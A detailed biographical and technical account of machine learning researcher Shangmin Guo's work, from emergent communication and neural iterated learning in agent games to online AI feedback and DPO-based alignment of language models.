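# Shangmin Guo's research career, from emergent communication to aligning language models

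## Education, posts, co-authors and present role

Shangmin Guo, also known as Shawn Guo, is a machine learning researcher who received a doctorate from the University of Edinburgh in 2026. Guo first studied the languages that artificial agents invent among themselves, then moved on to training large language models. Guo's best-known work is "Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback", a February 2024 preprint written as first author with researchers at Google DeepMind. It proposes a training method in which one language model judges pairs of responses that another has just produced. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Outputs* page for doctoral students in language processing, Hugging Face built the method into its Transformer Reinforcement Learning library, a free toolkit for training language models. Later alignment papers that cite the preprint include "Understanding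 the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms" (2024) and "Direct Advantage Regression" (2025).

Guo's research began with emergent communication, the study of signalling systems that artificial agents invent when they must communicate to solve a task. In iterated learning, each generation learns from the output of the one before, much as children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way. Guo later moved to preference alignment, which means training a language model to produce the responses that a judge prefers. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to score responses according to human preferences, then train the language model to score well on it.

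### Question answering in China

Guo studied computer science at the National University of Defense Technology in China from 2010 to 2014 and earned a first-class engineering degree. The only source for this is Guo's own profile on Twine, a marketplace for freelancers, and some of the profile's later dates differ from Edinburgh's.

Guo's first publications came two years after the degree. The computer science bibliography dblp lists three papers from 2016 and 2017 on its *Shangmin Guo* page, all written with Kang Liu and Jun Zhao of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bingning Wang led the first, on bringing outside knowledge to machine comprehension, the task of answering questions about a passage. Guo led the other two. One reports on a shared task, a competition in which several teams build systems for the same problem, in this case answering multiple-choice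 questions from school examinations.

The other concerns the Gaokao, China's national university entrance examination. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Which is the Effective Way for Gaokao*, tested two approaches on real exam questions. The first searched for the entities mentioned in a question. The second used neural networks to judge textual entailment, which means whether one piece of text follows from another. Search did much better on questions about entities, while the neural networks did better on questions about whole sentences. The team reported the best results of the time and concluded that a system would need both approaches for the real examination.

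### The master's in Edinburgh

Guo moved to Edinburgh in 2018 for a one-year master's in data science and, according to the Twine profile, passed with distinction. In the dissertation, *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, Guo (2019) objects that language systems learn from fixed collections of text, which contain people's descriptions of what they have seen and done but not the experience itself. This objection also applies fairly well to the examination papers. For the dissertation, Guo instead put agents in a small artificial world and let them work out a language there.

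Other researchers had already done this for things one can point at, such as shapes and colours. Guo chose numbers, because one cannot point at "three" itself. In the main game, a neural network called the speaker sees a collection of objects, such as two of type A and one of type B, and sends a string of symbols that have no meaning at first. A second network, the listener, receives only this message and has to rebuild the collection. Both networks are trained to reduce the difference between the original and the copy. The order of the objects does not matter, so the message needs to convey only how many there are of each type. Guo also removed a summing operation from the speaker's encoder, replacing a softmax function with a sigmoid, so that the architecture would not give the agents a built-in way to count.

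The agents learned to communicate quantities, and their codes worked for collections they had not met in training. But unlike human number words, the codes were not compositional, meaning that a reader could not work out what a message meant from the meanings of its parts. Iterated learning helped somewhat by raising topological similarity, a measure of how far similar meanings get similar messages, but changing the input had a clearer effect. When Guo gave the speaker the numbers as separate blocks, one after another, the languages became compositional. Guo concluded that a compositional language needs both input whose features are already separate and a process, such as iterated learning, that amplifies a preference for structure. The first condition is a large concession, since the experimenter then supplies part of the structure that the agents appear to invent.

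Ivan Titov and Kenny Smith supervised the dissertation, and their names appear again at the end of the doctorate. Guo also thanks a "Joshua Ren" for joint work on the iterated learning part. Guo co-wrote a 2019 preprint on the same subject with both supervisors, the two tutors whom the dissertation thanks (Serhii Havrylov and Stella Frank), and Yi Ren, who is almost certainly Joshua Ren.

### The doctorate and its co-authors

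The Twine profile gives a single date, September 2020, for a research assistantship at the University of Cambridge. This is probably when the job ended, because the profile has the doctorate starting that month, and the date it gives for the later Google DeepMind post is just after the DeepMind post ended.

Guo then joined the 2020 cohort of the UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) Centre for Doctoral Training in Natural Language Processing at the University of Edinburgh. The early plan, according to the university's *Cohort 2020* page, was to explore how languages that emerge among several agents could help transfer knowledge from one environment to another. The page lists the research topic as "Generalisability from Training Data in Deep Learning Systems" and the supervisors as Smith and Stefano Albrecht. The university's *Alumni* page lists the finished thesis as "Learning in Artificial Neural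 Networks through Interactions", with Smith and Titov as supervisors and an award date of 12 May 2026. Twine gives January 2025 as the end of the doctorate, but Edinburgh's date is the right one for the degree.

Ren is Guo's most regular co-author. The two appear together on nine papers from 2019 to 2024, counting a preprint and its published version once. In 2020 Ren, then a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, led a study of iterated learning in neural networks, with Guo as second author and Simon Kirby as last. Guo's dissertation credits Kirby with introducing iterated learning in 1999. Smith comes from the same tradition. *Kenny Smith* (Smith, 2025), a short professional profile, lists Smith as director of Edinburgh's Centre for Language Evolution and describes an interest in how repeated learning and use shape languages.

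Kory Mathewson, then a research scientist at DeepMind, co-wrote a December 2020 workshop paper with Guo, Ren and Agnieszka Słowik of Cambridge. Mathewson, Kirby, Albrecht and Smith all worked with Guo on the 2022 study of expressivity, or how many distinctions between meanings a language can convey. Albrecht works on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward, often with several agents at once. Through Albrecht, Guo also contributed to a 17-author overview of that subject and to work led by Samuel Garcin on choosing training environments.

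Guo also did some work outside research in these years. According to Edinburgh, Guo collaborated with BMW in China in 2021 to add boosting, a technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one, to the company's running systems. From December 2020, Guo also translated open programming courses for Chinese speakers on LinkedIn Learning.

### Google DeepMind and Cohere

From September to December 2023, Guo was a student researcher at Google DeepMind in Paris. Two preprints from this period appeared in February 2024, both with Mathieu Blondel as last author. Biao Zhang of Google DeepMind is second author of the paper on online AI feedback and a corresponding author with Guo and Blondel. Tianlin Liu of the University of Basel is third author of that paper and led the other, on decoding-time realignment, which lets a user adjust the strength of a model's alignment after training.

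Guo's next post was an internship at Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. The internship is dated March 2025 on Twine, and Guo is listed on dblp as one of many co-authors on the technical report for Cohere's Command A model from that spring. The research from the internship appeared in June 2025 and was retitled in September. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict what will happen when it uses a software tool. Florian Strub of Cohere is the last author, and Aaron Courville of the Université de Montréal is the fourth. Guo and colleagues thank Smith in a footnote for discussions that inspired the paper's comparison with mental simulation in people.

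Edinburgh's site lists the university's own student first in every entry for these papers, whatever the actual author order, which can mislead readers about who led them. The table follows dblp's author order.

| Year | Paper | First author | Guo's place | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model | Yi Ren | second | ICLR |
| 2022 | Expressivity of Emergent Languages | Guo | first | ICLR |
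| 2022 | Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths | Yi Ren | second | ICLR |
| 2024 | lpNTK: Better Generalisation with Less Data via Sample Interaction During Learning | Guo | first | ICLR |
| 2024 | Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback | Guo | first | preprint |
| 2024 | Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models | Tianlin Liu | second | ICML |
| 2024 | DRED: Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Data-Regularised Environment Design | Samuel Garcin | third | ICML |
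| 2024 | Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution | Yi Ren | second | NeurIPS |
| 2025 | Sample, Predict, then Proceed (the Cohere paper's first title) | Guo | first | preprint |

Most of Guo's honours come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Edinburgh lists four, including a spotlight paper award and a best reviewer award from ICML in 2024 and a place among the top reviewers at NeurIPS in 2023. It does not name the spotlight paper, but Guo had two at ICML that year and was first author of neither. The fourth honour is a grant of 165,000 hours of computing on graphics processors from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder.

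### After the doctorate

Guo's last post on record is the Cohere internship. The last dated affiliation is Edinburgh, given on the 19 September 2025 version of the Cohere paper. No dated source names a job after Guo received the doctorate in May 2026. Guo's entry on Edinburgh's alumni page has no link to a LinkedIn profile or personal website, though many other graduates' entries do. The undated Twine profile lists Guo as available for hire but still describes a doctoral student.

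Guo also uses the name Shawn, which makes the search harder. Some accounts under that name are certainly Guo's. The GitHub account Shawn-Guo-CN hosts the code for the master's dissertation, and according to an undated description there, its owner is a fourth-year student in the same Edinburgh programme. A Hugging Face profile for Shawn Guo points to that GitHub account and lists only one paper, the one on online AI feedback. A Shawn Guo has also published on language models for programming, but that may well be someone else, since dblp's list for Shangmin Guo included no such work as of October 2025.

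## How learning and use shape the languages of neural agents

In papers on emergent communication from 2019 to 2022, Guo and co-authors argue that the structure of a language depends on how new learners acquire it and on what its users need it to do. This idea comes from research on human language, where Kirby, Smith and two colleagues described two opposing pressures in 2015. A language that each generation must learn from limited examples tends to become simpler, and would end up with a single word for everything if nothing opposed this. A language that people use to tell things apart has to keep its distinctions, though it could do so with a separate, unrelated word for every meaning. Languages develop reusable parts when both pressures act together. It was an open question whether the same would hold for neural networks, which do not share the limits of human memory.

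### The referential game

Most of this work uses the referential game, in which a speaker sends a message about a target object and a listener must pick that object from several candidates. Both receive a reward when the listener picks correctly. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy version with four objects and four possible messages.

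| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | ba |
| red box | ba | aa |
| blue circle | ab | ab |
| red circle | bb | bb |

In the compositional code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so a listener who knows three of the messages can work out the fourth. In the arbitrary code, the second symbol still gives the shape, but an initial b means blue for a box and red for a circle, so the listener has to learn each case separately. Agents can win every round with either code, so their success rate doesn't show which one they are using.

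There are 256 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects. Only 24 of them are unambiguous, and 8 of those are compositional. The compositional share shrinks quickly as the game grows. In the full experiments, each object had one of eight colours and one of eight shapes, and each message had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. This allows about 3 billion compositional codes and roughly 10⁸⁹ unambiguous ones, so agents would almost never find a compositional code by chance.

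Ren and colleagues measured compositionality by topological similarity. For every pair of objects, they calculated how different the objects are and how many single-symbol edits separate their messages. The score is the correlation between these two distances over all pairs. The compositional code above scores 1. The paper gives 0.5 for the arbitrary code, but the correlation over its six pairs is −0.5.

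### Neural iterated learning

The team's method, neural iterated learning, typically runs for 80 generations. Each one starts with a new speaker and a new listener, both with random parameters, and has three phases:

1. **Learning.** The new speaker trains on pairs of objects and messages from the previous speaker, but only for a limited number of rounds. The new listener then learns from this speaker's messages by trial and reward.
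2. **Interacting.** The two play the game together, and both networks update when the listener picks correctly. A message that stands for several objects often leads to a wrong choice, so this phase removes ambiguity.
3. **Transmitting.** The speaker produces messages for the objects, and these pairs become the training data for the next generation.

Since compositional and arbitrary codes do equally well in the second phase, any preference for structure has to come from the first. Suppose the speaker trains on the pair "blue circle, ab". The update also changes the network's output for similar objects, so its message for a blue box becomes more likely to begin with "a". This is correct in the compositional code, where the blue box is "aa", but in the arbitrary code the blue box is "ba", so later training has to reverse the change.

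Compositional codes are therefore quicker to learn, which Ren and colleagues confirmed by training new speakers and listeners on codes with different compositionality scores. They also found that, early in training, a speaker learning a poorly structured code produces messages more regular than the code itself. The extra regularity disappears as the speaker memorises the exceptions. If training stops before then, the next generation inherits a slightly more structured language, and these gains accumulate over generations.

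Topological similarity depended heavily on the length of the learning phase. With 100 rounds, the speaker learned almost nothing, and similarity averaged 0.20 over the last ten generations. It reached 0.94 with 1,500 to 2,000 rounds and fell to 0.84 with 8,000. Agents that kept playing without resets ended at around 0.3, and in one of their final languages "aa" meant both a blue box and a blue capsule.

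Ren and colleagues then held some objects out of training. With 8 of the 64 held out, agents from the full method chose correctly 85% of the time, against 14% for agents without resets. With half held out, the figures were 56% and 10%. In the 8-object test, resetting only the speaker gave 60% and resetting only the listener gave 9%, so most of the benefit depends on the speaker relearning the language.

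Across many runs, topological similarity and accuracy on hidden objects had a correlation of 0.93. The runs differed in the length of the learning phase, which could have changed both scores, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Codes for numbers

The advantage of compositional codes also depends on how the networks receive their input. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019), the speaker described a bag with up to five objects of each of two types, and the listener chose among 15 bags. The speaker received the bag as two separately coded numbers, a picture or an unordered collection of objects.

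Iterated learning produced a compositional code for the separate numbers and a fairly regular one for the pictures, but it failed for the unordered collections. Listeners given the collections learned an ordinary emergent code faster than a compositional one, so compositional codes had no advantage that iterated learning could amplify over generations. This fits Guo's finding in the dissertation. The team reported one run per condition because training was slow, although they had seen little variation in exploratory runs.

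### Expressivity and the demands of the game

The other half of the position is that use shapes a language. The December 2020 workshop paper *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* compares languages from two kinds of game. Languages from games in which the listener must reconstruct the object were more expressive than languages from referential games, in which the listener only has to distinguish the object from others.

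In *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2021) then varied the referential game itself, borrowing the idea from experiments with people. The word "T-shirt" is enough to pick out a striped T-shirt from among cups, but if a plain T-shirt sometimes appears as well, people learn to mention the stripes every time. Their descriptions depend on both how similar the candidates are and how much they change from one round to the next.

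The study used 10,000 objects with four attributes of ten values each. The context is the set of candidates, and the team defined two properties of it:

- **Complexity** is the probability that the context contains an object similar to the target. For a context of C candidates it equals 1 − ((9,999 − n)/9,999)^C, where n is the number of objects that count as similar. If these are the objects that differ from the target in one attribute, n is 36.
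- **Unpredictability** is the expected share of the next context that was not in the present one, which equals 1 − C/10,000.

A larger context is therefore more complex but more predictable. To separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues also ran games in which the groups of candidates never changed.

They compared the languages by how well they transferred between games. After a speaker and listener finished training in one game, the team recorded the message for every object. They then trained a new listener on 90% of these pairs in another game and measured its accuracy on the remaining 10%. One language counts as more expressive than another if it does significantly better on at least one game and no worse on the rest. If each does better than the other on some game, the two are incomparable.

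The table shows the results for the hardest test, with all 10,000 objects as candidates. The complexity figures come from the formula above with n = 36, and the accuracies are averages over six runs.

| Candidates in the original game | Complexity | Unpredictability | Accuracy, changing context | Accuracy, fixed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | almost 100% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 31.9% | 18.8% |
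| 100 | 30% | 99% | 70.0% | 58.7% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 90% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| 2,500 | almost 100% | 75% | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| 7,500 | almost 100% | 25% | 78.1% | – |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0% | 78.3% | – |

When the context is fixed, accuracy rises with the context's complexity. At the same complexity, a changing context gives better results than a fixed one. The best languages came from games with 1,000 to 5,000 candidates, and Guo and colleagues concluded that expressivity is a trade-off between the complexity and unpredictability of the context.

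The rise is very clear, but the later fall is only about two points. None of the differences between the three best languages and the last two is significant on this test. On the test with 2,500 candidates, five of the six comparisons pass the usual 5% threshold, most of them narrowly. The paper also gives two averages for the language from the 10,000-candidate game on the hardest test, 78.3% in one table and 79.5% in another, a gap more than half the size of the fall. Games with 1,000 or 2,500 candidates still beat the largest game when the team used bigger networks and longer messages, which supports the trade-off. Overall, the evidence that too predictable a context can harm a language is suggestive at best.

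The choice of loss function also affects how ambiguous the agents' language is. With the loss function that earlier researchers had used, agents in games with up to 100 candidates ended up with fewer than 500 distinct messages for 10,000 objects. A contrastive loss, which trains the listener to pick out each message's object from all those in the batch, greatly reduced this ambiguity. Earlier studies often used between 2 and 20 candidates, so their languages may have been ambiguous for the same reason.

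### What the codes show about human language

In slides for the conference talk on expressivity, Guo and colleagues (2022) say that one reason to study referential games is to understand how natural languages originated and evolved. Critics doubt that the agents' languages are similar enough to human ones for this.

More structured languages may not generalise better. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, trained agents to reconstruct objects and tested them on new combinations of attributes. Agents trained on enough different objects handled new combinations almost perfectly. But accuracy correlated significantly with any of three measures of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings. In one typical setting, languages with over 98% accuracy had topological similarities anywhere from 0.11 to 0.64.

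This seems to contradict the correlation of 0.93 in the iterated learning study, but the difference in the size of the two worlds probably explains much of the discrepancy. Ren and colleagues used 64 objects, while Chaabouni and colleagues saw good generalisation only with about 625 or more. Agents in a small world may need a regular code to deal with anything new, whereas a large world gives them enough examples to find other solutions.

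Topological similarity is also a poor guide to how well a language generalizes. Chaabouni and colleagues found that only 11% of the languages scoring above 0.5 on it reached 80% accuracy on new combinations. The figure was 90% for languages scoring above 0.5 on a stricter measure of whether each position in the message tracks a single attribute.

Guo accepted the main result from Chaabouni and colleagues. The expressivity paper cites it and concludes that measures of compositionality do not predict expressivity well, and the number codes in Guo's dissertation had already generalised without being compositional. The claim about learning still stands, since Chaabouni and colleagues also found that new agents learn more compositional languages more easily, even when their architecture differs from the original agents'. Compositional languages would then spread because they are easy to learn,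 whether or not they help agents communicate about new objects.

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, compare neural agents with people on three findings. People learn compositional languages more easily, generalise better with them, and create more structured languages in larger groups. The researchers write that neural agents had reproduced only the first finding, for which they cite the 2019 paper on numbers among others. They suggest that this is because neural networks have enough parameters to memorise an arbitrary code, and because most experiments give speaking and listening to separate networks, while people do both.

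Neural iterated learning partly addresses the point about memory, since a short learning phase prevents the speaker from memorising everything. But the experimenters had to find the right length for that phase, and they kept the speaker and listener separate. The experiments are good evidence that limited learning can produce a compositional language in networks, though much weaker evidence about whether human language became compositional in this way.

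Other researchers have responded by adding more human constraints to the game. Rodríguez Luna and Hupkes (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, rewarded economical messages and varied the position, frequency and brightness of objects in images. The resulting languages were less redundant and generalised better. *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* adds a pressure to balance how informative a vocabulary is against how complex it is, because growing evidence suggests that human languages do this.

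*GlossoGen* (2026) extends the question to agents built on language models. It measures the languages they develop by the length of the grammar and the length of the messages once the grammar is known. If there is a trade-off between simplicity and expressivity, languages with shorter grammars should have longer messages. The paper finds no such relation (the correlation is 0.20 and not significant). One possible explanation it gives is that there was too little iteration, because the languages were measured before they were passed on to new learners. If so, the result does not count against iterated learning, which predicts the trade-off only when both learning and use shape a language.

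### How training on one example affects another

Compositional codes are easy to learn because training on one example changes a network's predictions on similar ones, and this also happens outside language games. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) studied the effect in image classification by following a network's predictions on examples with wrong or doubtful labels. The prediction often moves towards the true answer first, because of training on similar examples, and later moves back as the network memorises the given label. The team gave wrong labels to 1,000 of 50,000 training images. At the usual early stopping point, the network's best guess was the original label for about 70% of them. Averaging its predictions over time raised this to over 80%, so the averages make better training data for a second network.

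Guo, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *lpNTK*, turned the effect into a measure of how two training examples interact. If a network takes a small training step on example u, its prediction on example o changes by approximately

η · A(o) · K(o, u) · (label of u − prediction on u)

Here η is the learning rate and A(o) converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in probabilities. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, compares the directions in which the two examples would move the network's parameters. The labelled pseudo neural tangent kernel (lpNTK) reduces K to a single number, using the labels to set the signs of K's entries. If the number is positive, the examples are interchangeable, and learning one helps with the other. If it is near zero, they are unrelated. If it is negative, they are contradictory, though the team found few such pairs in practice.

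The project began as a search for a new bottleneck in iterated learning, one that would limit the examples the learner sees instead of its training time. Guo and colleagues removed images that the measure marked as redundant, then a tenth of the largest group of similar images, about 20% of the data in all. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, rose from 93.28% to 93.55%, a small but statistically significant gain. The method does not yet save any work, because it requires first training a network on all the data, and the computation required grows with the square of both the number of examples and the number of parameters.

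*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also gives a more general reason for caution. It finds that neural networks' tangent kernels improve less than the networks themselves as the amount of data grows. Guo and colleagues use the kernel more modestly, only to compare examples, but they calculate it from a single trained network, and the relations between examples can change during training. Tai, Zhang and colleagues address this more directly in *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, which studies how training on one example affects the loss on the others while the network is still learning.

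## Aligning a language model with feedback on its own outputs

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, argue that fixed training data weakens a popular family of methods called direct alignment from preferences (DAP). These methods train a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without the separate reward model that RLHF needs. The feedback is normally offline, meaning that developers collect all the pairs before training begins and don't update them as the model changes. Because the responses often come from another model, the model in training may learn to tell apart two answers it would never have given, and get no feedback on its own mistakes.

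To show the gap, the team calculated how likely GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, was to write its own summaries and those by Google's PaLM 2-S. The PaLM summaries were much less likely. Developers can avoid this gap at first by using responses from the model they are about to train, but the model moves away from those responses with every update.

### The DPO loss

The best-known DAP method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

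−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The prompt is x, the preferred response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The model being trained gives response y probability π(y|x), and the reference model, a copy from before alignment, gives it probability π_ref(y|x). Each log-ratio measures how much more likely a response has become since alignment began. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the reference, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

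Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred response is then about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, so the scaled margin is 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.57, the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

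IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared error instead, which pulls the margin towards a fixed target so that it doesn't grow without limit. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the scaled margin reaches 1.

The DPO loss works for any pair of responses, whatever their source. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage because it lets developers train on another model's responses. This flexibility also allowed Guo and colleagues to keep the loss and change only the source of the pairs.

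### Online AI feedback

Their method, online AI feedback (OAIF), repeats four steps:

1. Take a prompt and sample two responses from the current model.
2. Ask another language model, the annotator, which response is better.
3. Take one training step on this pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC.
4. Return to the first step with the updated model.

The annotator receives a description of a good response, followed by the prompt and the two candidates, and answers 1 or 2. The team used the probabilities of the two answers as a preference score. They averaged this score over both orders of the candidates, because an annotator's choice can depend on which response comes first.

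OAIF resembles reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a reward model learns from an AI's preferences and then scores new responses. RLAIF and RLHF also use new responses, but their reward model usually stays fixed and may become less reliable as the responses change. OAIF avoids this by having the annotator judge the responses directly. According to the paper's contribution statement, Guo proposed the idea, wrote the initial code and the prompts, and ran the first experiments, while Zhang ran the main ones.

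### The 2024 experiments

The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. In most experiments, the small PaLM 2-XS learned from the judgments of the large PaLM 2-L. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless answers. Each run started from a baseline model already trained on example responses.

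OAIF outperformed offline training with all three losses. When people compared online DPO with the other methods, they preferred it 58% of the time. The team also varied the annotator's size on the summarisation task and used Google's Gemini Pro to judge the results. The table shows how often online DPO won.

| Annotator | Against the baseline | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
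|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

Online DPO lost to offline DPO with either of the smaller annotators, so fresh responses did not make up for a weak annotator. Human raters saw less of a difference, giving online DPO with the smallest annotator 3.41 out of 5 for quality, against 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. In the last row, online DPO's high win rate over offline DPO could come from its fresh responses, its different source of judgments, or both. The comparison with RLAIF in that row doesn't have this problem because both methods learned from PaLM 2-L.

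A small annotator did better on the helpfulness task, where PaLM 2-S trained with feedback from the smaller PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons. With PaLM 2-L as the annotator, it won 89%. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weaker model can improve a stronger one because choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one.

They also tested whether developers could change a model's behaviour by rewriting the annotator's instructions. An annotator told to prefer helpful answers produced a model whose answers averaged about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average fell to about 90 with instructions to prefer helpful and short answers, and to about 40 with instructions to prefer helpful and very short ones. Quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, but stayed above the baseline's 3.19. With RLHF, the same change would have required new human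 labels and a new reward model.

The paper lists several limits. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and the team did not align any large models. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so the team left open how much AI feedback would help larger models. A single user's live feedback could in principle replace the annotator, but the model's behaviour changed visibly only after about 256,000 sampled responses, far more than one person could judge.

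### Changing the strength of alignment after training

DPO and RLHF both require developers to choose β. If it is too large, the model barely changes, and if it is too small, the model can drift into responses that earn a high reward but make little sense. Developers usually train several models with different values and compare them, which takes a lot of compute. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a way to try other values after training only one model.

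The method starts from a known formula for the ideal aligned model. If r(x, y) is the reward for a response, the ideal model gives that response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing β by a number λ gives a new ideal model, whose probabilities are proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_aligned(y|x)^λ

The reward no longer appears, so the two existing models are enough. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned one. Values above 1 approximate a model trained with a smaller β than the aligned one.

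Calculating this for every possible response would be impossible, so Liu and colleagues approximate it by applying the formula to one token at a time. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5, and the aligned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With λ at 0.5, the geometric means are 0.63 and 0.32, which become about 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling to add up to 1. With λ at 2, the result is 0.94 and 0.06.

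In a test on Reddit summaries, the team trained one model with β at 0.1 and varied λ to approximate training with β values from 0.2 to 0.01. Some of the smaller values gave better summaries than 0.1 did, and models retrained with those values performed similarly. The team also asked a public chat model how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions with λ at 0 and a warning with λ at 1, but its text began to lose coherence with λ at 10.

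The main drawback is that both models must run for every token, which doubles the time and memory needed. Liu and colleagues suggest instead using the method to find a promising β and then retraining once. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes training a single model to reproduce the mixture's predictions.

### Later versions of online DPO

In the documentation for its *Online DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face credits the 2024 paper with proposing the method. Users can supply either a judge that compares two responses or a reward model that scores each one. By early 2026 the trainer was one of the library's experimental features. Hugging Face tested it with a reward model on Pythia, a family of open models, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary.

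| Parameters | Baseline | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21.0% | 42.2% | 54.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 27.0% | 51.7% | 74.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 31.6% | 70.1% | 79.6% |

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, adapted the method to conflicting goals. Each training prompt begins with a weight for every goal, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The model writes two responses, a separate reward model scores them on each goal, and the response with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one. After training, users can set the weights themselves without retraining the model. This version gave better trade-offs than all the alternatives except one, which trained a separate online DPO model for each goal and averaged their parameters. That alternative scored higher on each goal alone but,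 in the team's view, balanced the goals less well.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches online DPO as a standard technique. In its version, a reward model scores several responses, and the highest-scoring response forms a pair with the lowest. In all these cases, developers kept the fresh responses but used a reward model instead of OAIF's AI annotator.

### Whether good offline data are enough

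The 2024 experiments could not fully separate the effect of fresh responses from that of a different judge. A Google DeepMind team separated the two effects in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a preference model on the same comparisons that the offline method used, then used it to judge fresh responses for the online method. Both methods used the IPO loss. With no extra preference data, online training still gave better results on four datasets for the same amount of drift from the reference model.

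The team then tested possible explanations for the gap. Neither the variety nor the quality of the offline responses could explain it, and it persisted with larger models and a different type of loss. Models trained offline were better at picking the preferred response from a pair but worse at writing responses. Offline results improved when the responses came from a source close to the starting model, a setup similar to the first stage of online training.

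Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the preferred responses matters most. They show that the model with the lowest DPO loss gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this is simply π_w, so the trained model is only as good as the preferred responses. In their experiments, better preferred responses consistently improved the results, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

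Pan and colleagues also conclude that online DPO amounts to imitating the preferred responses, but they analyse a version in which those responses are fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current model. In OAIF, the current model generates both, so the preferred responses can improve during training.

Good data from elsewhere can still provide answers that a model does not produce itself. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference training depends on what the model already produces, so it mostly reshapes existing behaviour. If the model never writes a good answer to some prompt, the annotator cannot choose one.

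However, DPO may not learn much from such outside answers. *P²-DPO* (2026), which deals with models that take images, argues that the training signal vanishes for responses the reference model would never write. Each DPO update weights a pair by σ(−m), where m is the scaled margin. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, so outside answers do have some effect early on. But the margin depends on relative change, so with β at 0.1, making a preferred response a million times more likely lowers the weight to about 0.2, even if the model would still almost never write it.

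Cost is a better argument for offline training. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents with offline DPO because online reinforcement learning is expensive. Its roughly 21,000 preference pairs all came from the model itself, just before the DPO stage, which fits the DeepMind result. The evidence for training on responses close to the model's own is strong, but collecting new ones at every step may not always be worth the cost.

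### Scores instead of comparisons

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, the annotator scores each response separately, because a choice between two responses does not show how much better one is or whether both are bad. The method samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average. It trains the model to imitate the responses, giving more weight to those that scored above average and less to those the model is now much more likely to produce than the reference model is.

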